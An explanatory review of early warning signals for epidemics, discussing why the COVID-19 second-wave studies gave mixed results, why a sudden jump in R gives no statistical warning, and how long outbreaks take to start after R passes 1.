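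In this simulation, the unfinished decline seems to have impaired the indicators more than the fast rise did. This is surprising, because a 25-day rise from 0.5 to 1 is far too quick for the settled formulas to apply. The large number of importations probably explains it. With 20 a day, many chains of transmission run at once and their random ups and downs largely cancel, so the simplest model predicts typical fluctuations of only about 6 per cent of the mean. On the 25-day ramp the mean rises by nearly 40 per cent, which is easy to see against so little noise. In the earlier worked example, with one importation every five days, fluctuations were 71 per cent of the mean and would have hidden such a rise. The indicators that did well after a fast rise were probably responding to more cases, not to slower recovery. They also used all the data up to the crossing, so a high score does not mean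 the signal appeared in good time.

Both faults were present in the real data. R took a median of 42 days to rise from its lowest to its highest value, ranging from 14 days in Denmark to 110 in France. It almost always began climbing again at once instead of staying at a low, constant value. The median lowest R was 0.77 and the median highest was 1.28, which implies a rise of about 0.012 a day. At that rate, R would take 19 days to go from 0.77 to 1. If infections last about 15 days, as in the simulation, counts at R = 0.77 need about 66 days to adjust, so even a country whose first wave had faded completely would not have met the theory's conditions.

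#### A high AUC with almost no detections

In the most realistic simulations, R stayed at 0.5 for 25 days and then rose to 1 in less than 50 days. Many indicators did badly, but the mean still had an excellent AUC. Even so, the significance test that Dablander and colleagues had used on the real countries detected almost none of the approaching waves in these simulations.

The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Suppose that the mean has a Kendall's tau of −0.5 in runs with a second wave and −0.8 in runs without one. These values are invented, but in the simulations the mean also fell in both groups, and fell less when a second wave was coming. The AUC measures how often tau is higher in runs with a second wave than in runs without one. In this example it always is, so the AUC is 1. The significance test checks whether tau is unusually high for a series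 with no trend, where tau would be around zero. A tau of −0.5 indicates a clear fall, so the test does not detect a rise.

A health agency can make only the second kind of comparison, because it sees one epidemic and cannot see the version in which R stayed low. It cannot treat a falling indicator as an alarm, since the indicator also falls when no wave is coming. It could in principle compare the observed fall with the fall expected from the first wave alone, but it would need a fitted model of the disease to calculate the expected fall, and early warning signals were meant to make such a model unnecessary.

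### Countries where R rose slowly

Proverbio and colleagues studied the same wave but asked whether the signals work in places that meet the theory's assumptions. They selected ten countries and regions that had good data and a second wave before mid-September 2020. They rejected places where more than 5 per cent of tests were positive, a sign that many infections were going unrecorded. For most of the ten, they estimated active infections by subtracting deaths and recoveries from confirmed cases.

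They then divided the ten by how fast R had risen and by whether the random fluctuations were close to a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The better group contained Luxembourg, Austria, Singapore, South Korea, the Italian region of Veneto and the Australian state of Victoria. The other group contained Denmark, Israel, Japan and Nepal. The next table gives the AUC of four indicators in each group after removing the trend in one of two ways, by subtracting either a bell-shaped moving average or the predictions of a time-series model (ARIMA) fitted to each location.

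| Indicator | Better group, moving average | Other group, moving average | Better group, ARIMA | Other group, ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Skewness | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

In the favourable group, variance was the only indicator that performed clearly better than chance with both methods, and its performance was only moderate. Autocorrelation, the most direct measure of slowing down, was barely better than chance at distinguishing the two periods.

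The longest lead was five days, in Luxembourg. Luxembourg was also the closest thing to a controlled experiment, since it tested more than 70,000 people a week in a population of about 600,000. The lead is uncertain because Proverbio and colleagues dated the crossing to the first day on which the estimated probability that R exceeded 1 reached 100%. R had probably passed 1 earlier, so some of the five days may have come after the actual crossing. They also counted any rising trend from 30 days before the dated crossing to five days after it as a success when calculating the AUC, so a score of 0.67 reflects detection around the crossing, not only before it.

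The contrast between 0.67 and 0.20 may not be due to speed alone, because speed and noise varied together. Denmark and Israel had both a fast rise and irregular noise. Japan and South Korea had similar, intermediate speeds, and Proverbio and colleagues placed them in different groups because of their noise. Only Victoria and Nepal might help to separate the two causes. Victoria had a slow rise with noise far from Gaussian, and its variance began to increase near the crossing but rose strongly only some ten days later. Nepal had a fast rise, but the article describes its noise as close to Gaussian in one passage and as strongly non-Gaussian in another. The groups are also small, with six places in one and four in the other, so moving a single country could change the averages noticeably.

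If the speed of the rise had only erased the signal, the AUC would have been about 0.5, not 0.20. The variance was instead falling consistently, which Proverbio and colleagues attribute partly to indicators that were still declining after the first wave. That decline therefore also affected the poor group, and the comparison does not show how much of the failure it caused.

Both studies of the second wave covered Luxembourg and Austria, but their results differed. Proverbio and colleagues found that the variance in both countries behaved much as theory predicts. Dablander and colleagues found one significant rise and four significant falls among Luxembourg's ten indicators, and no significant rises and three significant falls in Austria. One study used active infections and the other used new cases, and they also used different windows and covered different parts of the summer. An agency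 in Luxembourg in June 2020 would have had to make these choices without knowing which would give the right answer.

### Warnings before a rise in cases

*Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves* (O'Brien and Clements, 2021) reports the most favourable results. It covers successive waves in 24 countries up to June 2021. Dablander and colleagues cite what seems to be an earlier version with a stronger title, *Early warning signals predict emergence of COVID-19 waves*.

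O'Brien and Clements combined the standard deviation, autocorrelation and skewness into one composite score. Each day they compared the latest value with all earlier values since the end of the previous wave. They counted a warning when the composite exceeded its running average by two standard deviations on two consecutive days. Restarting the calculation after each wave removed much of the earlier decline that had distorted the other analyses.

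The composite missed about 28 per cent of waves, compared with 37 per cent for the standard deviation alone and 53 per cent for autocorrelation alone. Its warnings came on average 14.6 days before the first wave and 13.2 days before the second, but 5 days after the start of the third. In the United Kingdom it missed the first wave, gave a warning 48 days before the second and was 10 days late for the third.

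These leads are much longer than five days, but O'Brien and Clements measured them to the date when daily cases began to increase significantly on a fitted curve, not to the date when R passed 1. Cases can stay low for weeks after R passes 1, so a signal can come before the visible increase but after the threshold. O'Brien and Clements also seem to have counted a wave as missed only when there was no signal at all. The third wave had the lowest miss rate, 22 per cent averaged over all indicators, although the composite's signal typically came after the wave had begun. The main text gives no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how useful a long lead is.

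The first wave shows that such a signal need not come from slowing down. O'Brien and Clements point out that the virus arrived with R well above 1, so no country approached the threshold from below. Some indicators still gave a warning in some countries, because O'Brien and Clements had left the trend in their data, and the standard deviation of case counts rises when cases start to grow. They therefore recommend the composite as a general sign of accelerating cases, to use alongside ordinary trend analysis.

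The favourable and unfavourable studies agree that a quiet period before a wave is important. O'Brien and Clements attribute the late signals before third waves to the short gap since the second, which was only a week or two in some countries, including Argentina, Colombia and India. They cite Dablander and colleagues, who argue that infections must settle before a signal can persist. Warnings of the second wave came earliest in European countries, where restrictions had kept cases low and steady for longer. Those warnings came 27 days ahead on average, although a third of the European second waves gave none. A systematic review, *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, counts six studies of the later COVID-19 waves and describes their results as contrasting. The results differ partly because the studies define success differently.

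### Failures without a fast rise

Signals can also fail for reasons unrelated to how fast R rises, as Arnold and Ferrari (2025) showed in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*. They simulated measles in a population of 500,000 where vaccination of newborns dropped to between 60 and 80 per cent. Susceptible children accumulated gradually, so R rose slowly. The health service in the model tested everyone with fever and a rash, including people who had other diseases.

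With a perfect test, the AUC of the variance differed by 0.20 from 0.5, the value expected from guessing. With a test that was right 90 per cent of the time, the best signals kept their strength if other diseases caused a steady stream of rashes, even at an average of seven times as many as measles. But if the other diseases came in large outbreaks, as rubella does, every indicator fell to within 0.05 of guessing, because false positives rose and fell with the rubella outbreaks and hid the slow change in measles. Test errors, and not only speed, could therefore explain a missing signal before a fast outbreak.

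The first experiment on an epidemic in living hosts also had a negative result. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* describes populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna* exposed to the parasite *Ordospora colligata*. The researchers kept some populations at a constant temperature too low for an epidemic and warmed others until the parasite could spread. Warning signals were nearly as common in the constant-temperature populations as in the warmed ones.

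Limited sampling may have been part of the problem. In simulations that reproduced the experiment's sampling, the mean number infected still distinguished warming populations slightly, with an AUC of 0.62 over the first sixty days. The AUC was 0.46 for the variance and 0.45 for the autocorrelation, so both tended to fall slightly where theory predicts a rise. The complete simulated series had not shown the same pattern. The experiment compared warming with no warming, rather than fast warming with slow, so it cannot show whether a more gradual change would have given a signal.

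### How much of the failure is due to speed

The strongest evidence that speed itself shortens a warning comes from the Rijke tube, where only the speed of the ramp changed and the apparatus, starting state and sampling stayed the same. However, the tube has a different kind of threshold and provides far more data than any epidemic. The simulations deal with infections, but in the measles models a faster approach also meant a shorter record. This is realistic for predicting what an agency would experience, since a fast emergence always leaves a short record, but it makes it impossible to separate the loss caused by counts lagging behind R from the loss caused by having too few fluctuations to measure.

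The COVID-19 comparisons are weaker still as evidence about speed. Governments relaxed restrictions and people began to mix again soon after the first wave, so R rose quickly and before cases had settled. Adding more countries from the same summer would not help much, because these two main problems had the same cause. To separate their effects in real data, researchers would need places where R rose suddenly after months of low, steady case numbers, and places where it rose gradually after an equally long calm period.

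The water-flea system could provide a direct test. An experimenter could let all the populations settle, warm them across the same threshold at several rates, sample each equally often and measure the warning time before R reaches 1. For a steady ramp, the lag calculation predicts that the formulas for a settled system fail before the crossing, by a time proportional to the rate to the power −0.5. None of the epidemic studies has yet measured how warning time changes with the rate, so there are no exponents for an infection to compare with those from the laboratory tube.

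## Why a single jump across the threshold gives no statistical warning

On the 5-day ramp in the earlier worked example, an analyst would need roughly 80 independent cities to detect the rise in variance. If R instead goes from 0.5 to 1 in half a day, the variance rises only from 8 to 8.25, and the analyst needs about 8,000 cities. That signal is weak, but enough data could in principle reveal it. If R jumps in a single step, the variance does not rise at all before the crossing, so data from more cities cannot reveal a warning.

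Boettiger and colleagues list large, rapid changes in outside conditions among the causes of sudden shifts that should happen without any slowing down beforehand. For an epidemic, a short argument makes this general point exact and shows what it depends on.

### The argument

Suppose that a computer generates thousands of case histories with R fixed at 0.5 and with constant rates of importation, removal and reporting. At the end of each history, someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, R jumps to 1.2 the next day. If it lands tails, R stays at 0.5. Every history was complete before its coin was tossed, so the heads histories and the tails histories are random samples of the same thing. If X stands for everything recorded before the jump, then

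P(X | jump) = P(X | no jump).

Any statistic calculated from X also has the same distribution in both groups. This includes variance, autocorrelation, Kendall's tau, any combination of them, and the output of a machine-learning model trained on millions of examples. A randomly chosen heads history will score higher than a randomly chosen tails history exactly half the time, counting each tie as half a win, so the AUC is 0.5.

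The same result follows from Bayes' theorem. Evidence changes the odds of an event only if that evidence is more or less probable when the event is coming than when it is not. Here the case counts are equally probable either way, so they don't change the odds of a jump. If such jumps happen about once in ten years, the chance of one in the next month is a little under 1 per cent, whatever the past case counts.

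Better data would not provide a warning. With a perfect record of who infected whom, an analyst could estimate R very precisely, but the estimate would be 0.5 in both groups. The failures described so far differ mainly in that a signal existed, but short records, patchy reporting or false positives hid it.

The AUC will still scatter around 0.5 when the number of runs is limited. With 100 runs in each group, the typical error is about 0.04, so the best of ten uninformative statistics can easily reach 0.56. The two groups must also start from the same R. If the runs that jump begin at 0.9 and the others at 0.5, variance will separate them very well, but only because their starting values differ.

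The argument assumes that R and the other conditions stay constant until the jump, and that the timing of the jump does not depend on the cases. Either assumption can be false in practice, and the second can also appear false because of how researchers choose their examples.

### False signals in hindsight

Researchers often test warning signals on historical records chosen because something dramatic happened at the end. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this choice can produce a false signal. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size, and held every parameter constant so that nothing was pushing it towards collapse. Some runs still collapsed by chance. Just before collapse, variance and autocorrelation rose more often in these runs than in the full set.

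The ecologist John Drake suggested that this pattern might help forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings replied in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) by repeating the test on a system with a single resting point, which has no second state to collapse into. They selected the series that had wandered about 3.6 standard deviations from the resting point and found the same upward trends. A large chance excursion has to happen quickly, through many small steps in the same direction, and these steps raise both the variance and the autocorrelation of the window that contains them. The trend therefore accompanies any large excursion, whether or not a collapse follows.

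A similar bias could affect studies of epidemics that start with a jump in R. In the simplest model, if n people are infected when R jumps above 1, the chance that all their chains of transmission die out is 1/Rⁿ. With R = 1.2, this chance is 48 per cent for four cases and 23 per cent for eight. A jump is therefore more likely to start an outbreak straight away when many people are already infected. A study that selects only outbreaks that began soon after a jump will find high case counts just before them, even if the jumps came at random. To avoid this bias, a study has to include the jumps after which transmission died out, but surveillance records rarely identify them. Experiments with replicates avoid it, as Boettiger and Hastings point out, because the researcher keeps every run.

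### Jumps with a visible cause

The argument rules out a warning from case counts but not from other sources. For example, a government may announce months ahead that schools will reopen on a certain date. The case counts will contain no sign of that date, but anyone can read the announcement. *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold* notes that people rarely anticipate emerging diseases but often work out the root causes soon afterwards, which suggests that some of those causes were visible beforehand. Boettiger and colleagues make a related point about ecosystems: managers can't predict a shift with an outside cause if their remit excludes that cause, but widening the remit can solve the problem. In one of their examples, regular floods cause a group of lakes to alternate between low and high cover of an invasive weed. A flood forecast would give some notice of the next change,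 but records of the weed's cover would not.

Policy can also make the second premise false, because governments respond to case counts. Suppose that a government lifts restrictions once cases have stayed low for two weeks. Low counts then predict a jump in R, and the average count would have an AUC well below 0.5. An analyst could learn this from past reopenings, but the signal would reflect the government's rule rather than slowing down. It would also be the opposite of the standard signals, since the jump would follow a period of few cases and small fluctuations. An agency that relied on rising variance as a warning would therefore judge the risk to be lowest just before the reopening.

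### When cases make a jump more likely

Cases can also cause the jump themselves. In *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003) modelled an animal pathogen that repeatedly enters the human population with R below 1. Without mutation, every chain of transmission would die out, but each new infection has a small probability μ of being caused by a mutant with R above 1. This probability accounts for both the mutation rate and the chance that the mutant takes over inside its host and gets passed on.

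An average chain has 1/(1−R) cases including the import, so a mutant could appear in R/(1−R) new infections. When μ is small, the chance that an introduction produces a mutant is therefore about μR/(1−R). R/(1−R) is 1 at R = 0.5, about 2.3 at R = 0.7 and 9 at R = 0.9. A change in the environment or in human behaviour that raises R from 0.5 to 0.9 thus makes a mutation that could start an epidemic nine times as likely, even though R is still too low for an epidemic without it.

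The mutant's own R matters less. A single mutant infection can die out by chance, and in this model its chain survives about 31 per cent of the time if its R is 1.2 and 58 per cent of the time if its R is 1.5. Even an unrealistically high R of 1,000, one of the values that Antia and colleagues tried, could make survival only about three times as likely as an R of 1.2 does, because the probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

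The pathogen may need several mutations before R exceeds 1. In Antia and colleagues' jackpot model, only the last mutation raises R. The chance of emergence is then roughly proportional to μ raised to the number of mutations required, so if μ is 0.001, each extra mutation makes emergence about a thousand times rarer. Each extra mutation also makes the chance of emergence more sensitive to the starting R. Emergence is more likely if each intermediate form spreads a little better than the one before, and less likely if the pathogen must first pass through a form that spreads worse.

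Each infection is another chance for a mutant to arise, so case counts now carry some information about the timing of the jump. In the worked example at R = 0.5, the average number of cases is 4 on an ordinary day and 6 on a day when a mutant arises. Comparing the counts on the two kinds of day gives an AUC of about 0.69, which is close to the variance scores in the better group of COVID-19 countries but would be of little practical use. With μ at 0.001, the chance of a mutant on any one day is about 1 in 5,000 when there are four cases and 1 in 2,500 when there are eight, so an alarm that sounded at eight cases would nearly always be false. It is more useful to know that a slow rise in R towards 1, which early warning signals might detect, also makes a sudden jump more likely.

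Antia and colleagues applied this reasoning to monkeypox. They expected its R to rise slowly but stay below 1 as immunity faded, because smallpox vaccine gives about 85 per cent protection against monkeypox and countries stopped vaccinating after smallpox disappeared. They warned that the longer chains of transmission would give the virus more chances to adapt to humans. In that scenario, a slow rise in R that stays below 1 makes a sudden jump above 1 more likely. Monkeypox spread from person to person across much of the world in 2022, but the outbreak alone does not confirm the mechanism, because a virus can also exceed R = 1 without mutating if it reaches people with many more contacts.

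### Adaptation with and without an intermediate stage

Whether a mutating pathogen gives any sign of its progress depends on the route it takes. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) compared two four-stage routes with the same mutation rate. In the gradual route, R rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.9, then to 2. In the punctuated route, R rises from 0 to 0.1, stays there after the next mutation, and then jumps to 2. Every introduction from animals starts at the first stage, so the pathogen has to pass through all four stages within one chain of human cases.

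In one simulated example of the punctuated route, the pathogen entered the human population 6,173 times before it emerged. Only 0.16 per cent of the earlier outbreaks had more than two cases, and across repeated simulations they rarely had more than four. An observer would have seen thousands of small outbreaks and then an epidemic. The gradual route produced a much wider range of outbreak sizes, because some chains of transmission reached R = 0.9 and then died out. Outbreaks average ten cases at R = 0.9, compared with 1.1 at R = 0.1. The amount of warning also depends on how rare the last mutation is. When Arinaminpathy and McLean made it ten times rarer, the pathogen spent longer at R = 0.9 and caused even larger outbreaks before it emerged.

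These large outbreaks are a real warning, although no parameter has drifted. They occur when a pathogen evolves to a stage close to the threshold but dies out before crossing it, so they are evidence that such a stage exists. The absence of large outbreaks is harder to interpret. By 2009, H5N1 bird flu had infected more than 400 people with little or no spread between them, and the cluster sizes reported from Indonesia were consistent with both a single jump across the threshold and a series of smaller steps.

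Even a long run of failed introductions can't rule out emergence. After N failures, Arinaminpathy and McLean set the highest plausible chance of emergence per introduction at the value that would produce such a run half the time. This is 1 − 0.5^(1/N), or about 0.7 per cent after 100 failures and 0.17 per cent after 400. They conclude that failures beyond the first hundred add very little information. That seems too strong, since the limit still falls by three-quarters between 100 and 400. But the limit never reaches zero, and a pathogen at the limit would, by definition, have an even chance of emerging within the next N introductions.

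### A staircase of steps

The first premise, that R is constant before the jump, fails if R rises in several steps, as it might if a government lifted restrictions in phases or vaccination lapsed in one age group after another. Suppose R rises from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.9, then to 1.2, and stays constant between steps. The next table uses the same infection as the earlier worked examples.

| | R = 0.5 | R = 0.7 | R = 0.9 |
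|---|---|---|---|
| Settled mean number of cases | 4 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Settled variance | 8 | 22 | 200 |
| Relaxation time, days | 20 | 33 | 100 |
| Factor needed to reach the threshold (1/R) | 2 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Factor of the next step | 1.4 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

If the plateaus last long enough, the variance rises from 8 to 22 to 200, and an analyst would see a clear difference from a flat series. The steps roughly approximate a gradual rise in R, so early warning signals can show that R has risen.

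Case counts cannot show how large the next step will be. A second staircase might follow the same path up to R = 0.9 and then stop at 0.95. Until the last step, the two staircases produce statistically identical case counts, so the coin-toss argument applies again. On each plateau, existing methods can estimate the current R from the data, but the size of the next step depends on whatever is causing the steps.

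The current R determines how large a step must be to cross the threshold. A step takes R above 1 if it multiplies R by more than 1/R, so R must more than double from 0.5 but rise by only about 11 per cent from 0.9. In the example, the first step is proportionally the largest, a rise of 40 per cent, but it takes R only from 0.5 to 0.7. The last step is a rise of 33 per cent and starts an epidemic, whereas the same rise from 0.5 would have taken R only to 0.67.

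Knowing the current R is therefore useful if the typical size of the steps is also roughly known. If each step multiplied R by a factor between 1 and 1.5, with all values equally likely, the next step would have no chance of crossing the threshold from 0.5, a 14 per cent chance from 0.7 and a 78 per cent chance from 0.9. These probabilities measure vulnerability to the next step but do not indicate when it will come. They also depend on the assumed range of factors, and there is no past record for a new pathogen from which to estimate that range. A factor of 2.5, for example, would take R from 0.5 to 1.25 in a single step.

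The plateaus also have to last longer as R rises, because the relaxation time grows. If each step comes 60 days after the last, a plateau lasts three relaxation times at R = 0.5 but only 0.6 of one at R = 0.9. The counts never settle on this last plateau, so an estimate of R that assumes they have settled is least accurate there. When R jumps to 1.2, the mean has reached only about 12 cases instead of 20. An analyst who put that figure into the formula for the settled mean would estimate R at 0.84 and conclude that R would have to rise by 19 per cent to cross the threshold, when 11 per cent was enough.

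### How abrupt real changes have been

The clearest real example of a jump is the arrival of a new pathogen that can already spread. R was well above 1 when COVID-19 first reached each country, as O'Brien and Clements noted. Before then, the country had no cases from which to calculate a warning signal.

In theory, lifting restrictions comes close to a step, since it can raise R for every infected person on the same day. But in the second-wave data that Dablander and colleagues analysed, even the fastest rise, in Denmark, took 14 days. Proverbio and colleagues use a figure of about four days for COVID-19 to pass from one person to the next, so the Danish rise lasted three or four generations. That makes it a very fast ramp rather than a step, which is a jump within about one generation.

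The true changes may have been sharper than in these figures, because analysts smooth case counts before estimating R. Proverbio and colleagues used a seven-day window, which would make an overnight change in contacts appear as a rise in R over about a week. But governments often reopened in phases, and people took time to resume their old habits, so part of the gradual rise was probably real.

The size of the changes in R is clearer than their speed. R rose by roughly 66 per cent from the median low of 0.77 to the median high, and a 30 per cent rise from that low is enough to cross the threshold of 1. If the whole rise had happened overnight in a country where case counts had already settled, R would have gone well above 1 and the counts would have given no warning.

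#### New variants

The COVID-19 variants Alpha, Delta and Omicron raised the average R over all infected people gradually rather than in a single jump. A more transmissible variant has a distinctly higher R than the older strain, but it does not change R for people who already have the older strain. It starts as a small share of infections, and the average R rises as it replaces the older strain.

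Suppose an older strain has R = 0.8 and stays at about 1,000 cases because travellers bring in 20 new cases a day. A variant with an R of 1.2, 50 per cent higher, then arrives and has reached 10 cases. Infections last ten days on average, so the variant grows by about 2 per cent a day. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any of the three variants.

| | Start | Day 115 | Day 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
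| Cases of the older strain | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases of the variant | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Variant's share of cases | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Variant's R | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average R over all cases | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Early warning signals need R to approach 1 gradually. Neither strain's R does this, even though the average takes 230 days to rise from 0.80 to 1. The variant's R has been above 1 since its first case, and the older strain's R stays at 0.8, so disturbances do not fade more and more slowly in either strain as the average nears 1. The total count does change, because the variant's cases are growing exponentially.

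Even that is hard to see for a long time. Random fluctuations in the older strain have a standard deviation of about 70 cases, so the 100 variant cases on day 115 raise the total by less than one and a half standard deviations. By the time the average R reaches 1, the total has doubled. A rising mean or variance during those months could alert an agency before the average R crosses 1. This would count as a successful early warning by the usual measure, but the variant's epidemic would already be under way.

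## How much time remains after the threshold is crossed

Once R passes 1, a major outbreak is possible but may not start immediately, because many chains of transmission still end by chance. Epidemiologists call the time between R passing 1 and the start of a major outbreak the bifurcation delay.

The chance that a new chain dies out follows from what happens to its first case. In the birth–death–immigration process, that case either infects someone, with probability R/(1+R), or ends first, with probability 1/(1+R). Let q be the chance that a chain with one current case dies out. If the case ends first, the chain is over. If it infects someone first, there are two cases, and the chain dies out only if both lines do, which has probability q². Therefore

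q = 1/(1+R) + q²R/(1+R).

The solutions are q = 1, which applies below the threshold, and q = 1/R, which applies above it. At R = 1.1, 91 per cent of new chains still die out, compared with 67 per cent at R = 1.5.

These figures depend on how much cases differ from one another. *Epidemic modelling* (2008) shows that a major outbreak is less likely when the length of infection varies more. In the simplest model, the length of infection already varies a lot, and 33 per cent of chains survive at R = 1.5. If chance alone made some cases infect more people than others, 58 per cent would survive, the figure given earlier for Antia and colleagues' mutant. Superspreading, in which a few cases cause most infections, makes a chain less likely to survive.

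### The delay on a ramp

Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016), in *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, treat the delay as a survival problem, like the time until a machine fails. Suppose R reaches 1 at time zero and keeps rising at the sweep rate b, so that R = 1 + bt. New cases arrive at the importation rate a, and each starts a lasting chain with probability 1 − 1/R. The hazard, which is the rate at which successful chains start, is therefore

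a·bt/(1+bt).

The hazard is zero at the crossing and rises towards a, the importation rate, which it would equal if every importation succeeded. Integrating the hazard from the crossing to time t gives a(t − ln(1+bt)/b). The median delay is the time at which this integral reaches ln 2, about 0.69.

With one importation every five days (a = 0.2), as in the earlier worked example, the median delay after the crossing is about 86 days at b = 0.001 per day and 29 days at b = 0.01. While R is still close to 1, the median is roughly √(2 ln 2/(ab)), so a tenfold faster ramp cuts it to about a third. The settled formulas fail 100 days before the crossing on the slower ramp and 32 days before it on the faster one. A faster rise therefore shortens the period of unreliable statistics before the crossing and the delay after it by about the same factor.

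Dibble and colleagues checked the theory with 1,000 simulations at each of 7,200 combinations of settings, in populations of 100 to 10,000. Faster sweeps shortened the delay by an amount that depended on the importation rate. With about one importation a century, a tenfold faster sweep roughly halved the median delay, because most of the delay was the wait for an infection to arrive. With six or seven importations a year, it cut the median to about 15 per cent of its original length. This reduction is larger than the formula allows, and Dibble and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to their strict definition of an outbreak, which required, among other things, that at least 2.5 per cent of the population be infected at once.

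The formula also leaves out two things that shorten the delay. First, it judges each chain by the value of R on the day of importation, although R goes on rising while the chain is alive. Carmona and Gandon (2020), in *Winter is coming*, give the exact chance of survival when R changes over time. For a case that arrives on the day R reaches 1 and a ramp that continues, it works out as

1/(1 + √(πγ/(2b))).

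With infections lasting ten days (γ = 0.1), this is 7 per cent on the slower ramp and 20 per cent on the faster one. Dibble and colleagues' hazard gives zero for both. Using the exact chance for every importation after the crossing reduces the median delays to about 41 and 15 days.

Second, some transmission chains are already running when R reaches 1. The table includes them. Each ramp starts from settled counts at R = 0.5, and R keeps rising at the same rate after it crosses 1.

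| | 500-day ramp | 50-day ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep rate b, per day | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Median delay, R fixed at importation, days | 86 | 29 |
| Median delay, allowing for the later rise in R, days | 41 | 15 |
| Chance that a chain already present at the crossing takes off | 73% | 71% |
| Days after the crossing when the average count reaches 1,000 | 245 | 91 |
| R on that day | 1.25 | 1.91 |

On both ramps, the chain of transmission that becomes the epidemic has usually started before R reaches 1. The time an agency has left comes mostly from the slow growth of that chain, rather than from the wait for an imported case that starts an epidemic. On the slower ramp, R is 1.1 after 100 days, so cases are still growing by only 1 per cent a day.

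A chain of transmission is less likely to survive if R is about to drop. Carmona and Gandon found that a case arriving shortly before a season of low transmission has almost no chance of starting a lasting epidemic, even if R is high at the time. It may still lead to many infections before the chain ends. Kaye, Guzzetta and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying infectious disease epidemic risks*, make this point about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in northern Italy. Because mosquitoes are scarce there for much of the year, nearly every chain ends and the standard probability of a major outbreak is close to zero, even though large summer outbreaks can happen. They suggest that health agencies choose a number of infections that matters to them and calculate the chance of exceeding it.

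### The delay after a step

After a step in R, new chains have a substantial chance of survival from the first day. Suppose R jumps from 0.6 to 1.5, again with γ = 0.1 and a = 0.2 per day. At R = 0.6, the number of cases settles at an average of 5. After the jump, each case has a probability of 1/1.5, or two-thirds, of leaving no lasting chain.

With exactly five cases, the chance that at least one lasting chain starts would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 per cent. But the number present on the day of the jump varies, and it is often below five. Averaging (2/3)ⁿ over the settled distribution of the count n gives the chance that all of them fail:

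((1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6/1.5))^(a/(0.6γ)) = (2/3)^3.33 = 0.26.

The cases already present therefore start the outbreak about 74 per cent of the time. If they fail, a new importation has to start it. Importations arrive every five days on average and one in three starts a lasting chain, so the average wait for one that does is 15 days. The chance that no lasting chain has started by t days after the jump is 0.26 × exp(−t/15), which falls to 5 per cent by day 25.

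Cases grow at a rate of γ(R−1), or 5 per cent a day, so a large outbreak doubles about every 14 days (ln 2/0.05). The average count starts at 5 and reaches 100 after about 49 days and 1,000 after about 94 days. The step leaves about as much time before 1,000 cases as the 50-day ramp does, but the ramp also gives an observer 50 days of rising R before the threshold is crossed.

Dibble and colleagues also considered a step increase in the reproduction number. They found that the median delay depends least on the importation rate when the median falls just after the jump. The hazard rises sharply at the jump, so many outbreaks start soon afterwards and a moderate change in importations hardly changes the median.

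### Quiet periods above the threshold

The delay is useful only if someone realises that R has passed 1. Near the threshold, several introductions fading out is weak evidence that the infection cannot spread, though an agency may draw that conclusion. Ten introductions in a row will all die out 39 per cent of the time at R = 1.1, but only 1.7 per cent of the time at R = 1.5. A long run of failed introductions can therefore rule out a high R much more easily than one slightly above 1.

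The sizes of the failed chains are no more informative. In the simplest model, chains that die out at R = 1.25 have the same size distribution as chains at R = 0.8, with an average of five cases each. The distributions also match for any other R above 1 and its inverse, 1/R. At R = 1.25, one chain in five survives, but until one does, an agency that records only chain sizes cannot tell which of the two values applies. Dibble and colleagues warn that short, self-limiting chains do not show that R is below 1, and they regard telling a truly subcritical population from a delayed outbreak as a major difficulty in assessing risk.

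When R rises gradually, a longer delay before the outbreak also makes it worse. Dibble and colleagues found that, for a given infection and population, later outbreaks peaked higher because R had risen further. Suppose R rises by 0.001 a day in a place with very few importations. Six months after crossing the threshold, R is 1.18, and an outbreak would infect about 29 per cent of a fully susceptible population if R then stopped rising. After a year, R is 1.37 and the outbreak would infect about 48 per cent. If R instead rises in a single step, it stays at its new value, so a later outbreak in the same population need not be larger.

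After a long delay, an agency may also misjudge how far to reverse the change that caused the outbreak. If vaccination has been falling for years, restoring it to its level just before the outbreak may leave R above 1, because R could have crossed the threshold much earlier. Dibble and colleagues similarly conclude that elimination requires reversing conditions past the point where the outbreak began.

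An agency also cannot count on a fixed amount of time. *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease* shows that when each introduction is unlikely to lead to emergence, the number of introductions before emergence has a standard deviation about as large as its average. In Infection Control Today, Dibble said that a future warning system might offer a range from the first day to a year or two later.

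### Alarms raised after the crossing

Statistics that could not warn of a jump can change quickly after it. In the example above, the average count across many copies of the population rises from 5 to about 9 in the first week after the jump, and the variance rises from 12.5 to about 44. An agency with a single series would take longer to notice, because a 50-day window ending a week after the jump still contains 43 days of data from before it.

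Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026), in *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, tested signals on both sides of the threshold. They simulated 300 series for each of seven combinations of noise type and strength, and used an algorithm to estimate when the average number of infections most likely shifted. Where the shift came after R passed 1, they compared the trend in the statistics over the period ending at the crossing with the trend over an equally long period ending at the shift.

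Among reported infections, the variance was rising before the crossing in 26 to 58 per cent of these series, depending on the noise, and before the later shift in 69 to 100 per cent. Autocorrelation improved much less: it was rising in 45–58 per cent of series before the crossing and 49–78 per cent before the later shift. The poor results before the crossing are not surprising, because R rose from about 0.11 to 1 in 14.5 days, little more than half the average length of a reported infection (about 26 days). Relative to the length of an infection, this rise was faster than the 5-day ramp in the earlier worked example.

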